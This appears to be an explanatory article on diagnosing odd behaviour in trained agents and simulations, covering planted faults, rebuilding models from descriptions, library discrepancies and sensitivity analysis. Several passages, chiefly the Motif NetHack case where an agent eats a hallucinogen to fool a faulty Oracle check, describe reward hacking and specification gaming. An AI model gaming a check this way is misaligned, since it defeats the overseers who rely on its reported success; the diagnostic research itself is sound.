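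The last row shows how a bug can produce a sensible-looking preference. Suppose the program puts the robot back at the start after each parcel but treats all the deliveries as one endless episode. Turning left then earns 1 point at every step forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The large parcel gives only 2 points for four steps, so turning left is the better choice under the faulty program the robot learned from.

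Tiny tasks are useful for complicated agents too. ICLR Blogposts describes small NetHack rooms, each built to test one ability. In one room, two gems lie in a pile in random order, and the agent earns a reward only if it picks up the gem named "pick me up". Many earlier agents could see NetHack's menus only partly or not at all, so they could not have read the names. An agent that fails in such a room probably has a problem with its observations or controls, so the engineer can check those before blaming the difficulty of the full game.

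Researchers can also test extreme values for which they know the right answer. If both parcels in the corridor are worth nothing, every estimate should be zero, and any other number means reward is coming from somewhere it shouldn't. If the large parcel is worth 1,000 points, the estimate for going right should rise to 729. If it stays at 0.729, some part of the program is capping rewards at 1.

In larger tasks nobody can calculate the right numbers, so Tambon and colleagues used healthy agents as the standard. They varied the weight of the cart and the pole, or the spacecraft's gravity and side-engine power, to find the point where healthy agents' scores began to change. They then tested the faulty agents near that limit. They reasoned that an environment very close to the original would mostly give the same result, while one too different would disrupt any agent, faulty or not. Most of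 the faults showed up in at least half of the pole environments. The spacecraft environments were less revealing, perhaps because the task is more complex.

Finally, researchers should record the software versions, settings, seeds and date for every run, because the other checks are hard to interpret without them. Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) describe a bug in the standard software for training agents on Atari games. Until a release on 29 May 2026, an agent that tried to move down and left with the continuous controls took the wrong action. An agent trained before the fix may have learned to work around the error, and could do worse after it. Anyone who didn't record the version might blame the agent for the drop.

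If restoring the old versions brings the old behaviour back, the cause is among the things that changed, and the engineer can restore them one at a time to find it. If the engineer has restored everything on the list and the behaviour is still different, the cause is something that nobody wrote down. The NetHack researchers had reached that point when they asked Tuyls. Rebuilding the program from its description is a more drastic check, and can expose small details of the code that the description left out.

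### Can explanations help people find a planted fault?

Researchers have also built tools meant to explain why an agent acts as it does. Some mark the parts of the screen that influenced an action, some pick out short clips of important moments, and some break down the expected reward by source. These tools might help researchers find a bug faster, which they can test by planting faults deliberately.

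Rachum and colleagues describe an encouraging experiment by Olson and colleagues (2021), who hid the pixels showing the ship's position from an agent playing Space Invaders and asked non-experts to identify the flaw. The share who succeeded rose from 57% to 90% after they saw counterfactual states, which are altered game images that would have led the agent to act differently. The gain is large, but it concerns one flaw in one game. The flaw also suits the tool, since pictures are a natural way to show that an agent is ignoring part of a picture. Rachum and colleagues also cite a less encouraging result from Mills and colleagues (2023), who asked a language model to predict another model's behaviour and found that no explanation method did better than giving no explanation.

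Rachum and colleagues' proposed benchmark, EvalXRL, would compare many such tools on the same faults. A language model that can write and run code receives a broken agent, its source code and one explanation tool. It can use the tool as often as its budget allows, form a theory, test it, retrain the agent and submit a repair. A separate, sealed copy of the environment then measures how well the repaired agent performs:

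repair score = (repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken),

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. If the broken agent earns 40 points, a healthy one 100 and the repaired one 85, the score is 45/60, or 0.75.

The language model may be able to fix the agent without an explanation tool, so EvalXRL includes a control without one and credits each tool only with the improvement over that control. If the unaided repair scored 0.6 in this example, the tool would get credit for 0.15. In another control, the language model receives a plain description of the fault. The gap between that result and a perfect repair would show how much of the difficulty lies in fixing a fault that has already been found.

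The planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high in a data centre, a traffic-light controller trained in quiet periods and then used at rush hour, and several bad rewards in a small treasure-hunting game. Many of these are not strictly bugs, since the traffic-light code, for instance, has no errors. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one tool will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a fact about the agent that is unrelated to the failure.

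Nobody can yet say whether Rachum and colleagues are right, because the August 2026 paper presents a design without results, and its pilot had not yet been run. The faults are also hand-made, and Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that real systems have faults that their list leaves out, such as errors in the data supply and mismatches between training and deployment software.

Another weakness of the scoring, as a test of diagnosis, is that a repair can work even if the repairer hasn't understood the cause. For example, a penalty might have kept the StarCraft soldiers on the battlefield but left the faulty border open. Rachum and colleagues considered reading the transcripts to judge whether the language model had found the real cause. They expected such judgements to be subjective and unreliable, so they decided to keep them as notes outside the main score.

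## What does building the system again from scratch reveal?

Reimplementation means writing a new program from the system's description, whereas replays, restored versions and tiny test tasks are all ways of examining the program that produced the surprise. If the new program and the original behave differently, at least one of them contains something that the description does not. Agent-based modellers have published detailed accounts of several such attempts, including their mistakes.

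### Docking two models of culture

In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) asked whether one simulation could reproduce the results of another built for a quite different purpose. They called the exercise docking, after the joining of dissimilar spacecraft.

The rebuilt system was Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. Villages sit on a square grid, and each has five attributes, such as dress or language, with fifteen possible values for each. At every step the program picks a village, one of its neighbours and one attribute at random. If the two villages have the same value for that attribute, the chosen village copies its neighbour on another attribute where they differ. Similar neighbours therefore grow more alike, while neighbours with nothing in common never interact. A run ends with some number of separate cultural regions. Surprisingly, this number first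 rises and then falls as the grid gets larger.

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell tried to reproduce Axelrod's results in Sugarscape, a much bigger simulation whose agents move, eat sugar, trade and fight. They worked from a draft of Axelrod's paper rather than the code. They fixed the agents in place, put one on every square, limited their sight to the four nearest neighbours and replaced Sugarscape's rule for cultural change with Axelrod's.

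Axtell and colleagues distinguished three standards of agreement. Numerical identity means both programs give exactly the same numbers, which is possible in a model with random elements only if both use the same random-number generator and seeds. Distributional equivalence means the two sets of results are statistically indistinguishable over many runs. Relational equivalence means the variables are related in the same way in both programs; for instance, the number of regions rises and then falls with territory size in both. The team aimed for distributional equivalence.

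They made twelve comparisons. Nine varied the number of attributes and values, with ten runs of each model. These nine used the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every result from one model with every result from the other and counts how often each is higher. Ten runs each give 100 pairs. If the models produce similar results, each should be higher in about 50 pairs, and a split of 23 to 77 or more uneven counts as a difference. The test found no difference in any of the nine comparisons.

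The other three comparisons varied the size of the territory, with 40 runs of each model. The results were compared using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two models in the share of runs ending with at most a given number of regions. With this many runs, a gap above 0.304 counts as a difference. The gap was 0.225 on a 5 × 5 grid and 0.175 on a 10 × 10 grid, but 0.5 on a 20 × 20 grid, where Axelrod's model averaged 16.25 regions and Sugarscape 9.23. Relational equivalence still held, because both models had fewer regions on the largest grid than on the middle one.

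The cause was the order in which agents act. Sugarscape works through a shuffled list, so every agent acts once before any acts twice. Axelrod's program picks a village at random from the full set each time. Axtell and colleagues had noticed this difference beforehand but wrongly judged it too small to matter. In 400 draws from the full set of 400 villages, the chance that a given village is never drawn is (1 − 1/400)⁴⁰⁰, or about 37%, and about 26% of villages act at least twice. When Axtell switched Sugarscape to drawing from the full set each time, the average on the largest grid rose to 14.8 and all twelve comparisons passed.

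Passing such a test is weak evidence when there are few runs, because almost any two models will then look equivalent. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold is roughly 1.36 × √(2/n) for n runs of each model. With ten runs instead of 40, it would have been about 0.61, and the gap of 0.5 would have passed. Axtell and colleagues point out that researchers who hope for agreement therefore have a reason to run few simulations. It is better to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then run enough simulations to show that the actual difference is smaller. This is especially important for trained agents, since each run may take a lot of compute.

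### Ethnocentrism, norms and tags

Order effects also delayed Wilensky and Rand (2007), who rebuilt a model by Axelrod and Hammond in *Making Models Match*. In the model, agents of four colours decide whether to help their neighbours. Helping lowers the helper's chance of reproducing by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3. In the original, most agents ended up ethnocentric, helping only their own colour. Uri Wilensky wrote the first new version during Axelrod's talk about the model, and it seemed to confirm the result. One of Axelrod's graduate students then compared ten runs of each version. In the new version, agents cooperated 79.65% of the time instead of 74.15%, and 69.14% of them were ethnocentric instead of 76.31%.

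William Rand suspected that the mismatch came from how agents interacted, because neighbours moved simultaneously in the new version and in turn in the original. Changing this made no difference, and Wilensky and Rand then proved that the two methods always give the same totals. Next, Rand found that the student had misread a variable called "cc-count", which counted agents with an altruistic strategy rather than acts of cooperation. Correcting the measure made the match slightly worse.

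Two real differences remained. The new program let agents reproduce and die before they interacted, so newcomers could not improve their odds of reproducing. It also went through the agents in a fixed order, so the same ones always got first claim on empty squares. With both corrected, ethnocentric agents made up 74.73% of the population, close enough to the original to count as a match. Cooperation was 76.77%, which was still distinguishable from the original. Wilensky and Rand set that difference aside because the original paper's main claim was about ethnocentrism, so part of the mismatch remains unexplained.

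By contrast, Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, reproduced the results of Axelrod's 1986 model of social norms but overturned its conclusion. In the model, 20 agents can cheat for a gain of 3 points, which costs every other agent 1 point. Agents may punish cheats they see, and may also punish anyone who lets a cheat off. Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations, and cheating was rare at the end of all five runs. Galán and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm against cheating was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

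The norm collapses because agents have hardly anyone to punish when cheating is rare, so their willingness to punish can drift without affecting their scores. If it drifts low enough, agents that start cheating do well. Galán and Izquierdo also tried three other rules for choosing which agents reproduce, all of which let successful agents leave more copies. Under one of them the norm collapsed quickly and almost always. They found no bug in the original. The mistake was to generalise from five short runs, though longer ones would have needed more computing power than anyone had in 1986.

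*Replication, Replication and Replication* (Edmonds and Hales, 2003) examines a model by Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod in which each agent has a tolerance and a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1. An agent gives to another if their tags differ by no more than its tolerance. Riolo and colleagues had concluded that this rule can sustain cooperation even when nobody returns favours.

Edmonds and Hales wrote two independent versions of the original program. The two agreed with each other, and they matched the original when agents had three or more chances to give in each generation. With two chances, agents gave 42.6% of the time, against 4.3% in the original. The difference came from how the program handled ties. To decide who reproduces, the program compares each agent with a randomly chosen one and copies whichever has the higher score, but the published text gave no rule for equal scores.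 When Edmonds and Hales let the first agent win every tie, the rate fell to 4.4%.

They also used the matching versions to test what the result meant. When they changed the giving rule slightly, so that tags had to differ by *less* than the tolerance, donations stopped completely. An agent with zero tolerance gives to its exact copies under the original rule but to nobody under the strict one. They then added a little noise to the tags during reproduction, so that offspring resembled their parents without being identical. With three chances to give, the donation rate fell from 73.7% to 4.0%, or to 1.5% under the original's tie rule. If similar tags were enough to sustain giving, most of it should have survived.

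Edmonds and Hales say that rebuilding the model twice let them criticise the original with confidence. They conclude only that compulsory giving among identical copies can establish cooperation where agents can copy themselves exactly. Riolo and colleagues' broader claim rested on an artefact. A faithful rebuild alone would not have exposed it, because any rebuild that copied the giving rule would have produced the same high donation rate.

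### What written descriptions leave out

Axelrod describes a larger project in which he, Cohen and Riolo rebuilt eight well-known models, including Schelling's segregation model, and reached relational equivalence on all of them. Some descriptions of the models were ambiguous about the order in which agents update or how to handle ties. One implied that a variable had two possible values when it had three, and another gave a different stopping rule from the one used in the runs. In the subtlest case, 9/3 equalled 2 + 1 on one computer but not on the other.

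Where a description was ambiguous, the team sometimes chose the reading that reproduced the original numbers, which Axelrod calls "a dangerous practice". Ten ambiguities with two readings each give 1,024 possible programs, and a wrong one may match the original numbers by luck.

In response, Volker Grimm and other ecologists published a standard format for describing models in 2006, called the ODD (overview, design concepts and details) protocol. The overview gives the model's purpose, its entities and their variables, and the order in which everything happens. The design concepts explain, for example, what agents can sense, how they adapt and where chance comes in. The details cover the starting state, the input data and the rules of each process. *Advancing reproducibility and replicability in simulation* (Huang and Cetinkaya, 2026) lists a later update of ODD among recent efforts to make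 models easier to reproduce.

ODD requires authors to state the order of events, which caused trouble in two of these cases. But a good description helps only if the person rebuilding the model follows it. Axelrod and Hammond's written description already listed the four stages in the right order and specified that agents reproduce in random order. Wilensky's version, which began from a talk, got both wrong. An author who hasn't noticed that two scores can be equal also won't think to document a rule for ties, whatever headings the format provides.

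Published rebuilds are rare. Huang and Cetinkaya cite a search of six journals in which only 9 of 348 articles on agent-based modelling tried to replicate an existing model. The published cases probably over-represent failures, since successful rebuilds make less interesting articles. Axelrod's eight models are a better guide, because the team chose them before knowing how the rebuilds would turn out. Small discrepancies were common, but none made a major difference to the published conclusions. However, the team favoured simple models, and a modern training program has many more details that could be missed.

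### Five versions of one learning algorithm

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. TRPO, an older algorithm, enforces a similar limit with a more complicated calculation. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues examined details in PPO's code that its description had left out or treated as minor, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They ran PPO without these details and TRPO with them, and found that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from the details rather than from its new way of limiting updates.

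More recent evidence comes from *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025), which compares PPO in five software libraries on Atari games. These are some of the average scores:

| Game | Baselines | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Tianshou | RLlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 93.9 | 93.6 | 93.3 | 89.6 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | 407.2 | 418.4 | 410.6 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
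| BattleZone | 20,734 | 23,426 | 19,256 | 3.9 | 3,486 |
| Atlantis | 2,088,141 | 881,192 | 946,388 | 632 | 29,882 |

In each of 14 games, from Alien to Centipede, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all five libraries had the same average. The test does not identify which libraries differ. In Boxing, for instance, four libraries have nearly the same average, and RLlib accounts for most of the difference.

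Tianshou's figures may reflect a difference in measurement. A hit in BattleZone is worth at least 1,000 points, so an average of 3.9 is hard to explain as an ordinary score. Atari training programs often cap every reward at 1. Adding up the capped rewards would barely change a Boxing score, since a punch earns only a point or two, but would shrink a BattleZone score at least a thousandfold. The scores alone cannot confirm this explanation, but the student's misreading of "cc-count" is a reason to check the measuring code before blaming the algorithm.

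Even a trivial choice can decide what an agent learns. Suppose the corridor robot starts with all its estimates at zero, always takes the move with the highest estimate, and breaks ties by taking the first move on its list. It will always turn left if the list begins with "left", and always fetch the large parcel if the list begins with "right". If a description of the system doesn't give the order of the list, two teams could follow it exactly and report opposite preferences.

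### What survives a rebuild

Suppose a second team rebuilds the corridor from the published description, without seeing the code, and trains its own robots. Whether the new robots also turn left depends on why the original ones did.

| Why the original robot turned left | Does the left turn survive? |
|---|---|
| A loop skipped the sixth square, so the large parcel paid nothing | Almost certainly not, because the new team writes its own loop |
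| γ was 0.7, but the description left this out | Only if the new team happens to choose a value below about 0.79 |
| γ was 0.7, and the description gave the value | Yes |
| The written reward gave 1 point for either parcel | Yes |
| A faster robot always took the large parcel first | Yes, if the new robots also explore enough to learn this |
| A bug in a simulator that both teams use | Yes |

If a behaviour vanishes when a second team rebuilds the system from its description, that points to a bug or an unreported detail. If the behaviour persists, it may come from a specification flaw or a strategy, because the second team copied both the reward and the incentives. It may also be an artefact of a setting given in the description. Persistence doesn't show which of these is the cause.

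OpenAI's hide-and-seek game would be a good candidate for this test. If another team rebuilt it on a different physics engine, ramps would probably stop passing through walls, because that behavior exploited an error in the original engine. Seekers should still learn to surf on boxes if the new version also lets agents propel themselves without touching the ground. If the description the team worked from omitted that rule, surfing might disappear too, even though it was never a bug.

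The new program may also be at fault. Axelrod's team sometimes worked hard to find out whether a discrepancy was their own error. A second independent rebuild helps, as it did with the tag model. If the two new versions agree with each other but not with the original, the cause is probably in the original program or its description.

Agents retrained in a rebuilt environment may fail to rediscover a strategy just by chance. Suppose a strategy appears in only one training run in 20. Five new runs have a 77% chance of never producing it (0.95⁵), and it would take 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Researchers can avoid some of this effort by putting the original frozen policy into the rebuilt environment. If an exploit works there, it does not depend on the old environment's code. If it fails, it may have depended on that code, but a harmless difference in what the policy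 observes may also have disrupted its behavior.

Agreement also applies only to the settings that researchers tried. Had Edmonds and Hales tested the tag model only with three or more chances to give, they would have missed a tenfold difference at two. Teran-Somohano, Yilmaz and Smith (2017), in *Model Alignment Using Optimization and Design of Experiments*, propose searching for disagreement deliberately. If f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the two models' results at settings x, a search program looks for the settings that maximise

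|E[f₁(x)] − E[f₂(x)]|,

the gap between their average results. Researchers then run a fuller experiment around that point. In the short illustration they give, the gap grows from 0.2 at the start of the search to 5.7 after 1,000 steps. A search that finds no large gap is much better evidence of equivalence than agreement at a few settings from a published table, though it can still miss a narrow region of disagreement.

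### When two teams make the same mistake

All of this assumes that the second team would not repeat the first team's errors. Suppose engineers initially consider a bug and a cause in the specification equally likely. Suppose also that behaviour caused by the specification persists after a rebuild nine times in ten, while behaviour caused by a bug persists after a fully independent rebuild only once in 20. If the behaviour persists, the probability of a bug falls from 50% to about 5%. But if both teams use the same simulator, and half the likely bugs are in it, behaviour caused by a bug will persist just over half the time, and the probability will fall only to about 37%.

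Shared code is often hard to see. Three of the five PPO libraries score almost the same in Breakout, but they weren't developed independently. Stable Baselines3 descends from a copy of Baselines, and CleanRL's developers modelled their PPO closely on Baselines. The similar scores mainly show that the copying worked. They would be stronger evidence if the teams had worked only from the published algorithm.

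Two teams can write separate code and still share the same misunderstanding. Wilensky and Rand warn that a rebuilder who reads the original source too early may unconsciously copy its approach. They recommend rebuilding from the paper alone first, then contacting the original team and comparing the code. The first attempt exposes gaps in the paper's description, and the later comparison explains them.

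Language models greatly reduce the work of rebuilding a system. Huang and Cetinkaya cite work that uses them to generate simulations of logistics systems from plain-language descriptions, and they insist that researchers check the output independently. Ten programs from the same language model are not ten independent rebuilds, because the model may well interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way each time. Using different models, or a person and a model, would give more independence. Each model or person should also list the choices they made where the description left something unspecified, since that list is useful even if all the programs agree.

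### Models too large to retrain

Few organisations can train a large language model, and those that can are unlikely to repeat a full training run to explain one odd episode. But investigators can keep the model's weights fixed and rebuild everything around it, writing the tools, simulated files and scoring program again from a description. If the behaviour disappears, the cause was probably in the old set-up. If it persists, the cause is in the model or in something both set-ups share, such as the wording of the instructions.

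Results often do change in such cases. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, which draws on three years of testing language models, lists their sensitivity to the evaluation set-up among the main difficulties and offers a shared open-source library as part of the solution. A shared library makes results easier to compare, but it gives every user the same bugs, so at least one team should write its own for diagnosis.

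Rebuilding the set-up does not test the training. If engineers suspect the reward used in the last stage of training, they can take a copy of the model saved before that stage and repeat the stage with newly written reward code. They can also train a much smaller model with the same method. If the small model behaves the same way, the method is enough to produce the behaviour, but if it doesn't, it may lack the ability to behave that way.

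Testing other companies' models in the same scenario, as researchers have done with shutdown scenarios, takes even less work. But these models have learned from much of the same public text, and some have trained on each other's output, so a habit they all show may have a single source.

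## Does the behaviour depend on settings that should not matter?

A team that rebuilds a system from its description also copies the settings in that description, so a faithful rebuild can't show that one of those settings produced the result. To find out, researchers have to change the settings, which modellers call sensitivity analysis. A dispute about cooperation shows how much a result can depend on a setting that nobody thought about.

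In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May published a simulation in which players on a square grid play the prisoner's dilemma with their eight neighbours and with themselves. Two cooperators earn 1 point each. A defector earns b points (b > 1) from each cooperator it meets, and players earn nothing from any other encounter. After each round, every player copies whoever scored highest in its neighbourhood. Cooperators and defectors survived together in constantly changing patterns. For some values of b, the share of cooperators settled at the same figure regardless of the starting arrangement.

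In Nowak and May's simulation, all the players updated their strategies at the same moment. Huberman and Glance (*Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, 1993) objected that few natural societies have a clock that synchronises everyone's actions. They started with one defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. Simultaneous updating reproduced Nowak and May's pattern, but when players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations.

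Timing matters because of how the scores compare when b is between 1.8 and 2, the range the changing patterns require. Along a straight border, each defector exploits three cooperators and scores 3b, which is less than the 6 points of the cooperators opposite. If the whole front row of defectors switches at once, the border moves into the defectors' territory and stays straight. If only one defector switches, the defectors on either side of it each exploit a fourth cooperator and score 4b. This is more than the 7 points of the best cooperator nearby, so the new cooperator soon switches back. A defector at the corner of a block scores 5b, more than a cooperator's maximum of 9, so the corners keep advancing. Below b = 1.75, 4b is less than 7 and the new cooperator survives.

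Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperators and defectors could also coexist when players updated one at a time, for a range of payoffs, and on irregular arrangements of players. The intricate patterns and the constant share of cooperators were artefacts of simultaneous updating. Living among neighbours can still protect cooperation, but over a narrower range of payoffs than the first simulation suggested. Huberman and Glance also accepted that seasons can synchronise reproduction in some organisms, and for those simultaneous updating is a fair assumption.

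### One setting at a time, or all together

The simplest sensitivity analysis varies one setting of a standard set-up and holds the others fixed. Researchers usually plot the results as a curve. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends training several agents for each value and covering a wide range of values. A flat curve suggests that the setting hardly matters near the standard set-up, while a sharp change suggests that it matters a great deal.

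This method can miss a combination. Take the corridor robot with γ = 0.9 and all its estimates starting at zero. Let X₁ be 1 if the robot never explores and 0 if it explores enough to find both parcels. Let X₂ be 1 if "left" comes first in its list of moves and 0 if "right" does. The outcome Y is 1 if the trained robot turns left. It does so only if both settings are on, so

Y = X₁ · X₂.

A researcher who starts with both settings off and switches on either one will see no change, and may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

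Regression fits a formula to the results of runs in which many settings vary together. In this example, the best straight-line formula gives each setting a slope of ½ and explains two thirds of the variance in Y. Adding a term for X₁ · X₂ explains the rest, but a researcher has to think of including it.

Variance-based analysis, also named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, needs no such formula. The researcher treats the settings as independent random quantities and asks how much of the variance in the outcome each one accounts for. The first-order index measures what a setting does on its own:

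Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average outcome once Xᵢ is fixed. The total index also includes every interaction in which the setting takes part:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all settings except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if every setting but Xᵢ were known.

If a fair coin decides each of the robot's two settings, the robot turns left in a quarter of cases, so Var(Y) = ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. The average outcome is ½ when X₁ is on and 0 when it is off. The variance of those two averages is 1/16, and dividing it by Var(Y) gives X₁ a first-order index of 1/3. The total index uses the variance that remains when X₂ is fixed. This is ¼ when X₂ is on, because the outcome still depends on X₁, and 0 when X₂ is off. The average is 1/8, and dividing it by Var(Y) gives a total index of 2/3. X₂ has the same two indices by symmetry. The gap between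 1/3 and 2/3 shows that the two settings interact.

These indices depend on how often the researcher tries each value, as well as on the system itself. If nine in ten of the sampled robots never explore, the first-order index for exploration falls to about 0.09 and the index for list order rises to about 0.82, even though the robots work exactly as before.

Comparing all three methods on one agent-based model shows what each is good for. In the model, simulated foragers harvest a resource that regrows and spreads across a grid. The model has 15 settings, and the outcome is the number of foragers.

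| Method | Runs | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1,650 | For 11 of the 15 settings, some values wiped out the population |
| Regression | 5,000 | A straight-line formula explained less than half the variance, and one with 606 coefficients explained 70% |
| Variance-based | 17,000 | Single settings explained 46% of the variance, and interactions explained the rest |

Varying one setting at a time needed the least computation and was the most useful method for understanding the model. Its curves showed, for instance, that a low cost of harvesting could make the population swing so widely that it collapsed, while a high cost reduced the population. The variance-based index for that cost showed only that it was influential. Even after 17,000 runs, some of the indices were so imprecise that their uncertainty ranges extended below zero, which is impossible for a share of variance.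 A few extreme results also dominated the variance, with 61 of the 1,000 combinations in the regression sample supplying half of it. It makes sense to vary one setting at a time first, then vary several together to look for interactions.

### Trying to break the result

Both kinds of analysis can still miss a rare combination of settings that overturns a conclusion. *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models* (Miller, 1998) describes a way to search for such combinations. The researcher picks a conclusion of the model, and a search program, in Miller's case a genetic algorithm, changes many settings at once to find the combinations that undermine it most. Miller tested the method on World3, a model of the global economy, population and environment, and found small nonlinear effects that strongly influenced the results.

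Miller's method is much like the search for disagreement between two models in the previous section, but it needs only one model. For a trained agent, the search could look for settings that make an odd behaviour disappear, or that make it appear in an agent that normally behaves well. Researchers have to limit the search to plausible values, because almost any result will fail if the settings can be absurd. Finding a counterexample also doesn't show how common such cases are. For example, the NetHack agent lost 40% of its score at full moon, but full moons are uncommon.

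### Six thousand training runs

The usual design for a variance-based analysis starts with two separate lists of N random combinations of settings. For each of the k settings, the researcher makes another list by copying the first and replacing that setting's values with those from the second. Running every combination takes N(k + 2) runs. The forager model had 15 settings and used N = 1,000, which gives 17,000 runs. Ten settings and N = 500 would take 6,000 runs, and a learning agent would have to be trained from scratch for each one.

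*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) advises modellers to use this method only if they can do many runs, or at least enough to build an accurate emulator, which is a fast statistical model that predicts the results of runs nobody has carried out. But an emulator may well miss a sudden switch in behaviour if few of the original runs used settings near the switch.

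Testing settings takes much less compute when nobody has to retrain the agent. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 3,072 samples to test a measure of which parts of the screen influence an agent. The two settings in the test belonged to the measure, so the researchers could reuse agents they had already trained. Engineers can also avoid retraining by freezing a policy and varying the starting positions, the observations or the physics. This shows what triggers the behaviour in the finished agent, but not which training settings produced it.

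Most recent work on training settings, or hyperparameters, is much more modest. *AdaKP* (2026), which presents a way to choose practice material for language models that learn to reason, varied five settings one at a time in eleven runs. The average score always moved by less than a point. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran a similar test on a method for combining several rewards. The method's average accuracy in mathematics ranged from 54.45 to 60.72, always above the 51.15 of the better of two rival methods. Its advantage over these rivals is therefore fairly robust, but the size of its lead is not, because the default settings gave the highest average of all those tried. Neither analysis could detect a combination like the corridor robot's.

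Elsewhere, changing just one setting drastically altered performance. *SoK* (2026), which examines common mistakes in reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, showed this by training 20 agents with the default settings of the PPO algorithm and 20 with each of three modifications. The ranking also depended on when the researchers measured performance, because two of the modified versions were still improving when training ended at 2.5 million steps. According to work cited in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), the settings that matter vary widely from one environment to another. A clean result in one game is therefore weak evidence about another.

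Changes that improve an algorithm's performance can also make that performance more dependent on careful tuning. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found this with several ways of rescaling an agent's estimates of how much better one action is than another.

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies on 114 collections of recorded behaviour, without letting the agents act in the environment during training. This took nearly a million GPU-hours. Tuning changed which algorithms looked best. On 49 of the collections, an algorithm called IQL scored below another, BCQ, with settings based on the original publications, but above it after tuning.

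That is about six GPU-hours per policy, so a 6,000-run analysis at the same rate would take roughly 37,000 GPU-hours. Even this project typically made only 200 runs for each algorithm on each collection. Variance-based analysis also requires an evenly spread sample, and many of these runs came from a search that favoured promising settings. However, Omi and colleagues released every policy with its settings and score, so anyone who finds an odd behaviour in one of these agents can replay the others and see which settings it occurs with.

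Replays matter because nearly all this work measures scores, and a flat score curve doesn't show that the behaviour stayed the same. To diagnose a surprise, researchers should measure the behaviour itself, such as the share of episodes in which the robot turns left.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained a NetHack agent whose behaviour changed completely with the wording of a prompt. They wanted to give the agent some common sense about the game. The language model Llama 2 read pairs of short game messages, such as "The door opens.", and chose the one that suggested more progress. A second network turned these choices into a numerical reward, and the agent learned from a weighted sum:

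r = α₁ · r(language model) + α₂ · r(task).

In the hardest task, the agent earned 50 points for standing next to the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues report that the new agent succeeded about 30% of the time, while *AI Finds A Way* gives the figure as 40%.

The researchers saw that the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse contains a hallucinogen, which it killed and ate. While the agent hallucinated, other monsters appeared to it as random creatures. It stood beside one without attacking, and eventually that monster looked like the Oracle. The software checked only for the Oracle's symbol in a neighbouring square, so it recorded a success.

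The last step could work so often because pressing Enter changes the hallucination without letting any game time pass, so the agent could keep pressing it safely. NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster, and if each is equally likely to appear, the agent needs about 137 changes of appearance for a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle. If each change took a turn, a weak character would rarely survive that long beside a monster.

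This is a specification flaw, because the check worked as written but accepted something its designers didn't want. Klissarov and colleagues also blame the combination of rewards. An agent trained only on the language model's reward played cautiously and much as people do, and one trained only on the task reward never found the trick. They call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that are harmless separately can produce bad behaviour together.

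This describes what happened in training, but it understates the flaw in the task reward. An agent could have earned that reward with a hallucinated Oracle from the start. The agent trained on it alone played too poorly to exploit the flaw. The language model's reward taught the agent to survive, fight and explore, and those skills made it able to use the trick. Testing each reward separately, or testing the task reward with any weak agent, would therefore have given false reassurance.

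The researchers then reworded Llama 2's prompt while keeping its meaning very similar. The agent trained with the new wording went down through the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The new wording had changed Llama 2's preferences, which changed the reward and therefore what the agent learned. When the task was to earn a high score, the same rewording made no significant difference.

The exact wording of a prompt is a good example of a setting that should not matter. A small rewording produced an agent that didn't cheat, so the hallucination doesn't support a general claim that agents trained this way cheat. In the agent that did cheat, though, the hallucination was part of a strategy and not an artefact, because eating a mold and then sparing a monster makes little sense in ordinary play, and both steps fit the reward for seeing the Oracle. The wording helps to explain which strategy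 training found, and that strategy earned reward because the check was faulty.

In another experiment, Klissarov and colleagues changed the task so that success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. Newly trained agents still reached the Oracle, though less often, which confirms that the intended route was learnable. The researchers could have tested for the strategy directly by counting how many yellow molds the agents ate under each rule. If the agents ate molds to register a false success, they should have stopped under the new rule, when this no longer worked.

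### Fragile strategies and robust bugs

A genuine strategy should change when its consequences change, so some fragility is expected. The corridor robot that has explored both ends turns left when γ is 0.78 and right when it is 0.80. A sensitivity analysis would find this abrupt change, which is evidence that the robot is weighing a small early reward against a large late one.

A bug, by contrast, can produce the same behaviour across many settings. If a faulty loop leaves the large parcel without a reward, the robot will turn left for every discount factor, learning rate and random seed that allows it to learn at all. Reporting that the result held across hundreds of settings would make the mistake look more convincing.

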